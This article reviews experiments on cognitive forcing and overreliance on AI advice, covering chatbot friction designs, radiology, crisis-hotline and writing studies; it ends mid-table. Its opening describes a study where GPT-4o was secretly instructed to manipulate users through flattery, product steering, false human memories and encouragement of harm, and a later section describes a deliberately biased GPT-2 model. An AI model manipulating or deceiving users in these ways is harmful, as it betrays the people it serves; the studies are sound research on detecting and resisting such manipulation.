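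A required reply was less successful in *AI Watchdog*, a study of chatbot manipulation led by a team at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 150 people to plan a week in Paris and then to research the pros and cons of social media for a presentation. GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's replies live, but on ten of the 28 turns it had hidden instructions to steer the user. On those turns it flattered people, favoured one product, claimed human memories, introduced topics nobody had raised, or encouraged something harmful. The user made a choice after each of them.

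In two of the five groups of 30 people, an animated dog monitored the conversation. When a separate AI model detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Two more groups got a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

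| Group | Followed the chatbot's steered recommendations | p, compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing | 60.0% | .073 |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | .073 |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | .004 |
| Warning with a required reply | 63.0% | .147 |

Only the plain warning made a significant difference. For example, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than another nearby. Half of the people who got no intervention chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the plain warning.

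The researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would reduce compliance the most. Instead, compliance was 9.3 percentage points higher with it than with the plain warning, although that difference was not significant either (p = .194). The groups were too small for precise estimates. By a rough calculation from the published averages, requiring a reply could have changed compliance by anywhere from a 1-point decrease to a 20-point increase. Compared with no intervention, the warning with a reply could have lowered compliance by as much as 18 points or had no effect. The experiment gives no reason to add a required reply to such a warning, but it doesn't show that the reply made the warning less effective.

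The researchers suggest that a warning can change behaviour quickly and without much thought, whereas writing a reply takes attention that people need to examine the chatbot's message. This would reverse the dual-process argument for forcing, because the extra thinking would itself be the distraction. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not measure attention or mental effort.

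A simpler possible explanation is that many people soon typed whatever let them continue. The detector gave people about 13 warnings in 28 turns, nearly a third of them on turns where no manipulation was scheduled. Having to write 13 replies is tedious, and the system accepted any text of any length. The researchers did not report what people wrote, which would be the first thing to check. The students in *Think Before You Accept* had to justify their decision about one particular suggestion, which may have given them more reason to examine it.

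Compliance in this experiment is similar to overreliance but not the same, because accepting a suggestion that followed a compliment counted as compliance even if the suggestion was good advice. The hotel was plainly the worse choice, but other suggestions may have been good ones. The researchers also gave people choices after some ordinary turns but did not report the results, so it is unclear whether the warnings also made people reject good advice.

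The main planned outcome was whether people noticed manipulation, which they could report by clicking a flag beside a message. None of the interventions significantly changed this, and 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative turns. People who got the plain warning resisted more of the steering but did not report noticing more of it, perhaps because they saw no point in flagging a message they had just been warned about.

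### Six ways to make a chatbot harder to use

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested designs that interfere with every exchange between a writer and a chatbot. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words to essay questions, one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of six altered versions. The table gives their average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 5, that they felt a strong sense of ownership over the writing.

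| Design | What changes | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is readable only while the user holds down four keys | 3.00 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the AI replies | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply is readable for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | The AI replies with one sentence | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | The user writes at least 20 words and gets about half as many back | 3.92 |
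| Elenchus | The AI only asks questions | 4.25 |
| Writing alone | No AI | 4.71 |

All six altered versions significantly increased ownership, workload and time compared with the ordinary chatbot. An answer took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and roughly twice as long with Think Multiplier or Elenchus.

Chen and Gero also tested memory. After an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, participants tried to write down what they had written earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 for text written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.88 for text written alone. Every altered version except User Echo significantly improved recall. Participants also tried to pick out their own sentence from four options. They succeeded 63% of the time for text written with the ordinary chatbot, and only Less is More and Elenchus significantly improved this rate.

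User Echo is the version closest to the judgement-first design, and its results show a weakness of that design in writing. Many people wrote down a real opinion before the AI replied, but they could then ask the AI to turn it into finished prose and use the result. Chen and Gero suggest that people don't necessarily read such prose carefully. In the meal task, a person's first answer was a complete decision, so she couldn't miss it if the AI disagreed, but a writer's first thoughts are incomplete, and the AI can build a faulty paragraph around them without contradicting her.

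Some participants also found ways around the rules. Chen and Gero had programmed Think Multiplier to reject text padded with repeated sentences, so one participant added long strings of single letters and another pasted in the AI's earlier answers. One participant called writing 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off".

None of these results is about overreliance itself. Chen and Gero planted no errors and did not grade the texts, so it is unknown whether any version led to better writing or fewer accepted mistakes. Ownership and recall seem to depend largely on how much of the text people write themselves. Writing without a chatbot gave the best average results on both and took less time than any of the six altered versions. A harder-to-use chatbot is therefore worth the extra time only if it provides something that writing without one can't, such as better arguments, and the experiment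 did not test for this.

### Waiting or engaging?

Cognitive forcing designs for writing tools usually delay the AI's text, so any benefit could come from the delay or from what the writer does while waiting. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who Thinks First?*. They asked 398 people to write at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources.

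One group wrote alone, and another had a standard chatbot that would write text on request. A third group used a design called Engage-to-Unlock, in which the chatbot at first would discuss the essay but not write it. It offered to write text only once an AI model judged that the person's draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. The fourth group's chatbot also began with guidance, but it offered to write text at the same point as it had for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what the person using it had written.

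| Average | Alone | Standard chatbot | Time-matched | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the chatbot | – | 3.35 | 5.40 | 7.70 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | – | 47.2% | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging passages afterwards | 21.0 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |

People copied far less with Engage-to-Unlock than with the standard chatbot, but the time-matched group copied just as little, spent as long writing and reported similar effort. So these changes don't seem to depend on making people engage first. They could come from the delay or from the guidance, which the standard chatbot did not offer. Guidance may have been more important, because the Engage-to-Unlock group sent four-fifths of their messages in the guidance mode, and fewer than half of those who unlocked the writing mode ever used it.

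Waiting did not ensure that people in the time-matched group wrote an argument. When the writing mode became available to 60 of them, only 22 had written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. The delay design in the 2021 experiment relied on people thinking during such a wait.

Two problems weaken the comparison between the time-matched and Engage-to-Unlock groups. Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group separately, after the others, so its members may have differed from the start. Also, only 64% of that group ever got the writing mode, compared with 92% of the Engage-to-Unlock group, partly because a faulty timer kept it from 14 people. The time-matched group therefore had fewer chances to copy and may have copied less than it otherwise would have, so making people engage first might reduce copying more than these figures suggest.

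Copying counts as adoption in Welzel and Vincent's sense, and the copied sentences may have been accurate. The closest thing to a test of overreliance came afterwards, when everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. Four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that did not follow from it. People spotted only about half of the flawed passages, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

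When people in the Engage-to-Unlock group spotted a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for users of the standard chatbot. These figures leave out the flaws people missed, so they don't by themselves show better judgement. Across all the flawed passages, the Engage-to-Unlock group found and correctly identified 44%, compared with 38% for the standard chatbot group and 45% for the time-matched group, and neither difference was significant. Participants saw the passages after they had finished writing, so the experiment can't show whether anyone accepted wrong suggestions while working on the essay.

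The Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages faster than the other two chatbot groups, and apparently no less accurately. Su and colleagues suggest that thinking about the sources early saved these people time later. But people who wrote without AI had to do all of their own thinking, and they took 21.0 minutes to judge the passages, about as long as users of the standard chatbot. If early thinking were the whole explanation, they should have been fast too. The Engage-to-Unlock group may also have wanted to finish after spending nearly half an hour on the essay, although the time-matched group had written for just as long and did not speed up as much.

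The extra work did not seem to bother people much. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their effort significantly higher with Engage-to-Unlock (5.15) than with the standard chatbot (4.47), but they were not significantly more frustrated. They also did not feel significantly more ownership of the essay, although all six altered chatbots increased ownership in Chen and Gero's experiment. Chen and Gero's participants could compare the versions because they tried all of them within an hour, whereas each of Su and colleagues' participants used only one.

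## Experiments on medical and emergency decisions

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public with little at stake. Doctors know far more about their task and have better reasons to be careful, but there is only thin evidence that they catch an AI's mistakes without forcing or benefit more from forcing than the public does. Experts often follow wrong advice too. In the one experiment that asked radiologists to judge first, they followed wrong advice only slightly less and also made less use of good advice. Forcing did not reduce bias in a study of psychiatric emergencies, and a forcing checklist failed in a trial with doctors and no AI.

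### How often radiologists follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

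| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still did far worse than when the AI was right. These drops in accuracy probably overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged without one.

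*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the missing comparison, but it is a much smaller study. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's annotations and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23% when they saw the false mark. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that false marks don't affect very experienced readers.

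In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), radiologists' scores were about as consistent when they saw AI output next to the scan as when they didn't, though residents tended to give higher overall likelihood scores with AI.

Doctors can also underuse AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected its good suggestions or not known how to ask for them, but in either case a step that made them warier would not have helped. The review also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. A hospital may therefore face both overreliance and underreliance among the same staff.

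### Judging the X-ray before seeing the AI

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the judgement-first design on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then clicked a button to see the output and could revise their answers.

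The judgement-first group's final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89% of findings, compared with 91% in the other group (one-sided p = .04). Both figures are high because most findings are absent from most X-rays. When the AI had flagged a finding, the radiologists agreed it was present 65% of the time if they had judged first and 71% if they had not.

The 60% threshold helps to separate the influence of the flag from that of the image. A finding that the AI puts at 59% should look much like one at 61%, but only the second is flagged with a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the output at once, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. In the judgement-first group, it rose from 25% to 40%. The flag probably caused little of that smaller rise, because these radiologists hardly ever changed a diagnosis after seeing one. The 13-percentage-point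 difference between the two rises is a better estimate of how much influence the flag gained by appearing early.

The radiologists in the judgement-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. For them, judging first was almost the same as working without the AI. The lay people in Chen and colleagues' diabetes experiment also answered first, but they deferred to the AI far more often.

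Fogliato and colleagues had expected the early display to have more influence, but they were surprised by how few revisions radiologists made. They suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort and that people are reluctant to reverse a decision. Radiologists who went back had a long form to review, with 33 findings per image. Experts may also be selective about which advice they believe. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these agreed with their own judgement.

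Experts don't always stand by their first judgement, though. The Psychiatric Times debate article *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* cites a 2025 study of mental health decisions in primary care. When the AI contradicted physicians' initial judgement, they changed their treatment recommendation to match it in nearly two-thirds of cases, sometimes inappropriately. The effect of a judgement-first design must depend heavily on whether members of a profession tend to keep their first judgement, and nobody can assume they will do so as the radiologists did.

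### What the radiologists gained and lost

The table gives accuracy on findings where radiologists usually agree on what an X-ray shows, which makes the answer key most reliable for these findings.

| | AI shown at once | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: radiologist right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong: radiologist right | 62% | 66% |

Each decision was yes or no, so every error on wrong advice counts as overreliance and every error on right advice as underreliance. Overreliance was 38% when the AI's output appeared at once and 34% when radiologists judged first. Underreliance was 4% and 6%. With so few radiologists, the drop in overreliance is no larger than its standard error. If both differences are real, judging first reduced the number of correct decisions overall, because this AI was right on 94% of all findings. At that accuracy, the two-point rise in underreliance loses about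 eight times as many correct decisions as the four-point drop in overreliance adds.

Radiologists missed 16% of the real findings when the AI output appeared immediately and 17% when they judged first. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 91% and 90%, but it is less informative because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Reporting nothing on any X-ray would have scored 93%.

Whether radiologists saw the AI's flags at once or judged first seemed to matter less for findings that need immediate care, where mistakes are most dangerous. When the AI flagged such a finding, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they judged first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested in a new study. It fits Hullman's suspicion that interruptions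 mainly help people who were not paying attention, since radiologists presumably look carefully for life-threatening findings whatever the software does.

Radiologists could mark a finding for a second opinion. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they asked for one 22% of the time if they had seen the AI's output immediately, compared with 9% if they had made their own judgment first. These estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. The usual measures of reliance don't capture this effect of early display, but asking a colleague is a sensible way to handle a disagreement with the AI without simply accepting or ignoring its answer.

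The judgement-first group found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though the difference was not significant. They also rated it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 from the other group, even though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, thinks professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate friction better than consumers do. The radiologists' ratings offer little support for this, but people who almost never changed a diagnosis because of the AI may have been right when they said it hadn't helped.

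### Newer work on who reads first

In many breast screening programmes two readers assess each mammogram, so the order of opinions can also be varied there. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared cases in which an AI gave the first opinion with cases in which a radiologist did. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had found. Final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The study compared sources of advice, so it doesn't show what second readers would have decided before seeing any opinion.

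The same paper describes trials in which the AI acts as an independent reader, and cases where the two readers disagree can go to arbitration. In one, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent human readings and preserved cancer detection, but it increased arbitration by 38%, which meant more work for the arbitrators. Independent reading has the same purpose as a judgement-first design, but it avoids the weakness that Fogliato and colleagues found, because a disagreement automatically gets another look and the radiologist doesn't have to decide alone whether to withdraw a diagnosis.

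Keeping the first reading independent can be hard in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that, in a German screening programme, the list of waiting examinations showed whether the AI had classified each one as normal. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations together in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. A rule that hid the AI's marks on the image until the radiologist had made a judgement would have achieved little if the list still showed the AI's label.

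### Biased advice about people in crisis

An AI's errors can also form a pattern that people can't see in any single case. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly assigned his race and religion, so the same situation might involve a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another.

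The advice came from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers trained one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men, and another to treat the groups equally. Some participants saw a recommendation to call for police or medical help. Others saw a flag only if the model detected a risk of violence. A baseline group had no AI.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and asterisks mark statistically significant results. The first four rows compare African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary did not mention. The last two rows show how strongly a suggestion to call the police influenced participants.

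| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American man | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |
| Clinicians: AI suggests police | – | 2.82* | 0.87 |
| Non-experts: AI suggests police | – | 3.82* | 0.99 |

People who decided without AI showed no significant bias. Biased AI recommendations introduced one, and clinical training gave little protection against it. The clinicians' results are more dependable than the non-experts' because the researchers recruited clinicians through hospitals and removed only 15 duplicate responses from them, compared with 2,347 from non-experts recruited through social media and university mailing lists.

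The flags did not bias decisions, largely because people did not act on them. Among non-experts, even the unbiased model's flags had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.18). Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags (1.57) but not to the biased model's (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model's calls for police may have been too frequent to be believable. If so, clinicians were somewhat selective about which flags they followed, which is what designers want. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals puts the difference between the clinicians' two odds ratios at the edge of statistical significance.

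The same method shows that people clearly followed the biased model less when it gave flags instead of recommendations, and that bias against Muslim men was clearly smaller with flags. For African-American men, the difference between a biased recommendation and a biased flag could be due to chance in both groups.

A flag doesn't interrupt the user, so it isn't a forcing step. It leaves her to decide whether a risk of violence justifies calling the police, much as an explanation without a recommendation leaves her to work out the answer. Adam and colleagues measured disparities between groups, not whether each decision was right, so the study can't show whether flags would also lead people to miss dangerous callers.

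### When forcing did not reduce the bias

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a 2023 paper on decision support in depression care, noted that researchers had not explored how forcing would affect psychiatric decisions. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of the study, which had 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about the risk of violence, especially among people with a low need for cognition.

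The best explanation may be that participants could not see the error. In the 2021 meal task, a user who stopped to think could see the rice that the AI had missed. But a recommendation to call the police about an agitated man can look reasonable, and the bias is that a white man in the same state would have got different advice. Nobody can discover this by thinking harder about one call. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that Adam and colleagues' participants also did not know that the models could be biased.

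Judging first could still help in principle, because people in Adam and colleagues' experiment made unbiased decisions without AI, and someone who records such a decision first only has to keep it. But she might reasonably change it when the AI warns of violence, since sending an unarmed medical team to a dangerous man could be disastrous. Green and Chen's participants showed less racial bias when they judged first, but their algorithm did not use race, and the bias came from how people used its estimates. Judging first may therefore not help when the advice itself is unfair.

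Another possible explanation is that the forcing was too weak to stop people from getting past the extra step without thinking much. The result for need for cognition fits this, since people who dislike effortful thinking are the most likely to do that. That result also agrees with the usual summary of the 2021 experiment, but Ghosh and colleagues' study of writing tasks found no such pattern. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to tailor the step to the person.

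The choice of participants probably matters less than it might seem. In Adam and colleagues' study, clinicians and non-experts followed biased AI recommendations to a similar degree, so neither group had much existing resistance for cognitive forcing to strengthen.

The small number of participants is a more serious concern. If the 373 people were split equally among the three forcing designs and a group without forcing, and judged about as many calls as Adam and colleagues' participants did, the estimates of racial bias would have been about as imprecise as in that study. By a rough calculation, even if a forcing design removed the bias completely, a comparison of two such groups would detect the effect only a third to a half of the time. The failure to find a reduction is therefore weak evidence that forcing can't work against biased advice, though it is still a good reason not to rely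 on it.

### A forcing checklist with no AI

Cognitive forcing came from medicine, and O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested the original idea there in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a randomized trial with doctors and medical students. They wrote ten short cases, most of them meant to trigger a particular error of thinking. One group solved the cases with a checklist called SLOW, which they had to complete on screen before moving on to the next question. They used it to consider whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The other group solved the same cases without the checklist.

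The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1 (p = .49). The researchers had hoped for a gain of ten percentage points, or one more correct case out of ten, and calculated that they needed 168 people to detect it. They ended up with 76 because about three-quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so a gain as large as they had hoped for is unlikely among those who finished.

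The checklist did not slow people down much. Its users took 1,472 seconds in total and the control group took 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds per case that was not statistically significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through it. They had also put a running timer on the screen to create a sense of urgency, which conflicted with the checklist's purpose of slowing people down.

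Lack of knowledge may explain some of the failure. Sánchez concludes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that attempts to correct bias alone have had inconsistent results. O'Sullivan and Schofield say their cases needed no advanced knowledge, but all except one participant got the case on base rates wrong. A reminder to consider the opposite doesn't explain how to combine a test result with the frequency of a disease.

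The researchers also asked 20 doctors and students to think aloud as they worked through the cases, most of them with the checklist. Those who used it liked it. Some reconsidered how they had first framed the problem, and others kept a wrong diagnosis but made a safer plan in case they were mistaken. The trial measured only whether answers were right, so it could have missed that benefit.

These results are stronger evidence against prompts for reflection than against judgement-first designs. The SLOW checklist prompted doctors to look for mistakes in their own reasoning but gave them no new information. A judgement-first design can at least show users an answer that differs from their own, although the veterinary radiologists mostly kept their own answers when this happened.

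### Written cases and real patients

None of these forcing experiments involved decisions about patients in care. The radiologists had a single X-ray of each dog and no medical history, and they knew that their answers would not affect the dog's treatment. Most of O'Sullivan and Schofield's volunteers closed the browser when they got bored.

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch says that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. If clinicians feel more accountable with real patients, experiments with written cases exaggerate overreliance, and forcing would have less to correct in a clinic. Time pressure could have the opposite effect. A 2026 review cited in the Psychiatric Times article reported that up to 30% of physicians reversed a correct initial diagnosis when they were short of time and saw a wrong AI suggestion. Those physicians had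 already formed their own judgement, as a judgement-first design requires, but this did not protect them from the error. On a crisis line, there may not be time to form a judgement first.

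## Ratings, interviews and the price of the extra effort

A forcing step can require more effort, take more time or make users like the system less, but these effects don't always occur together. A 30-second wait, for instance, takes time but needn't involve any thought. It helps to separate four measures: how hard people feel they worked, how complex they find the system, whether they say they want to use it, and how long they take.

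Experiments often find that cognitive forcing increases some measures of user burden but not others. In the 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, it raised only perceived complexity, though they did not report the time people took per decision. In the essay experiment by Su and colleagues, Engage-to-Unlock increased perceived effort and writing time, but the whole session took about as long as with the standard chatbot.

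### Does mental effort feel bad?

The prediction that people will dislike cognitive forcing assumes that they dislike thinking hard. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) tested this assumption in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* by combining 170 studies that used the NASA Task Load Index, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries, including healthcare workers, soldiers and students. They compared each task's average effort rating with its average rating on the questionnaire's frustration item, which they used to measure negative feeling.

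For every extra point of effort on the 100-point scale, negative feeling was 0.85 points higher (95% interval 0.73 to 0.96). David and colleagues checked whether this link varied with 15 characteristics of the tasks and the people, such as education, feedback and control over the work. Only the continent made a significant difference, with a weaker but still clear link in Asia. They conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. They suggest that millions of people play chess because the rewards outweigh the effort, not because they enjoy the effort itself.

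However, the average rating for negative feeling was 34.6, well below the midpoint, so the typical task was not very unpleasant. The analysis also compares different tasks, so it doesn't show what happens when a designer adds effort to the same task. If the link held in that case too, the extra effort that Su and colleagues' participants reported with Engage-to-Unlock should have raised their frustration by almost 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but frustration did not rise significantly.

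The commentary *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026) objects that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. It adds that the tasks may not have included thinking that people start voluntarily, which theories of motivation predict will feel good.

*Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025) supports this distinction. In two studies, 902 people read difficult passages, then rated how much effort the task demanded and how much they had put in. Demanded effort was associated with unpleasant feelings and mental depletion, while invested effort was associated with pleasant feelings and motivation. A forcing step is designed to demand effort, but a user who reads the AI's explanation because it contradicts her first answer may also be investing effort, which a single question about difficulty would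 not capture.

### People can misjudge what helps them

Buçinca and colleagues supported their predicted trade-off by citing a classroom experiment that closely resembles a judgement-first design. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the active class, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. In the passive class, the instructor solved the same problems while students listened and took notes. The handouts, slides and solutions were identical. Each student had one class of each type, on different topics. One group had the active class first, and the other had the passive class first.

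After each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They were also more likely to want all their physics courses taught in the passive style.

Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed, 14 described frustration and confusion, and 16 enjoyed the lecture more. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the struggle as a sign that they weren't learning, when it was part of what helped them learn. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning more accurately.

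Results from other classes are mixed. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, found that students felt they had learned more from the active sessions, and suggests that more advanced students may be better at evaluating their own learning. If so, an experienced doctor's opinion of a forcing design may be more reliable than that of somebody doing the task for the first time.

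In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. People had to decide whether the fat content of a meal was above a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. Sixty-five people used both kinds, which makes this a more direct test of preference than the 2021 experiment.

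| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred the ingredient list, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it than with the other version. They also trusted it more and found it more helpful. A repeat of the experiment gave the same main results. Accuracy across all the questions was about the same with both versions, so people who chose the list lost little accuracy. The ratings were a poor guide to how well people caught errors, but this doesn't show that people prefer what makes them perform worse. Neither version used cognitive forcing.

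Preferences also depended on how the researchers collected them. When 183 other people had to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision, 62% preferred the photographs. So did 8 of 11 people who thought aloud while making real decisions in the laboratory. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made people examine the explanations and so acted as a form of cognitive forcing. A company that tests a decision aid by asking users to think aloud may therefore learn what they like when they are thinking carefully rather than what they will like in everyday use.

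### What a low rating predicts about use

Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2021 that users might resist forcing designs, but they did not test this. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva goes further in Communications of the ACM, writing that in consumer products "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", but he gives no figures. He also describes the meta-analysis by David and colleagues as showing that people prefer to avoid mental effort, but it measured how effort felt. David and colleagues warn that what people choose to do can differ from how they feel while doing it.

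The best evidence that ratings predict choices comes from research on studying. Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, had people try two ways of studying, rate both and choose one for the future. One study compared mixing different kinds of material with studying one kind at a time, and two others compared self-testing with rereading. In all three, people who found a method more effortful thought it less effective, and those who thought so were less likely to choose it. In the one study that tested long-term memory, people who chose the more effortful method remembered more.

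Kirk-Johnson and colleagues compare two reasons for avoiding a demanding method. People may dislike the effort, or they may mistake it for a sign that the method isn't working. The results support the second reason, although they come from correlations among ratings and choices. A designer needs to know which reason applies. Evidence that a forcing step helps catch errors might persuade someone who thinks the step is useless, but someone who knows it works and finds it tiring needs a lighter step or a better reason to make the effort.

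Deslauriers and colleagues tried the first approach. Near the start of another physics course, the instructor gave a 20-minute presentation on why active learning works and why it can feel as if it doesn't. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning's effectiveness had improved, and 75% said the presentation had helped. The researchers describe no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the classes. In an article by Radboud University, Bijleveld recommends rewards, such as visual effects or sounds, to help people work through a task when they simply find the effort unpleasant.

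The people who rate a system often don't decide whether to keep it. Deslauriers and colleagues cite research in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching went back to lectures, many because students complained. A hospital manager could likewise drop a forcing step because of staff complaints, even if it was preventing mistakes and most staff would have put up with it.

Designers also drop features they expect users to dislike before anyone measures their effects. Chen and Gero discarded several ideas for slowing chatbot users down, including shaking text, random capital letters and long waits. They thought a long wait would be out of proportion to a short exchange and likely to feel "punitive". That seems reasonable, but it means experiments tend to test the more tolerable designs, so user ratings may understate how much people would dislike forcing in general.

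None of the forcing experiments described so far both let people turn the forcing off and recorded how many did. Su and colleagues' experiment came closest, since more than half of the people who unlocked the writing mode never used it. But the chatbot stayed in guidance mode until they switched, so some may have stayed out of inertia, and they had only one essay to write. In the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, ten of 12 people said they would want at least one of the forcing prompts in their everyday tools, but they didn't have to act on that answer. A proper test would give people a decision aid for several weeks, let them turn forcing on or off, and randomly assign whether it was on at the start. If ratings from the first day predicted who later turned it off, they would be useful evidence about adoption.

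### How often the AI must be wrong for forcing to pay

Even a design that everyone accepted would not be worth using if it caused more mistakes than it prevented. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. If forcing raises accuracy by *G* points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *L* points when the AI is right, the overall change is

*e* × *G* − (1 − *e*) × *L*,

and forcing breaks even when *e* = *L*/(*G* + *L*).

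Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 averages allow a rough estimate, although the researchers did not make this calculation themselves. For the choice of ingredient, forcing added 19 points when the AI was wrong and apparently subtracted about 5 when it was right. The break-even error rate is then 5/24, or 21%, slightly below the 25% in the experiment. The table shows the expected change per 100 decisions at other error rates, assuming *G* and *L* stay the same.

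| AI's error rate | Right choices gained | Right choices lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
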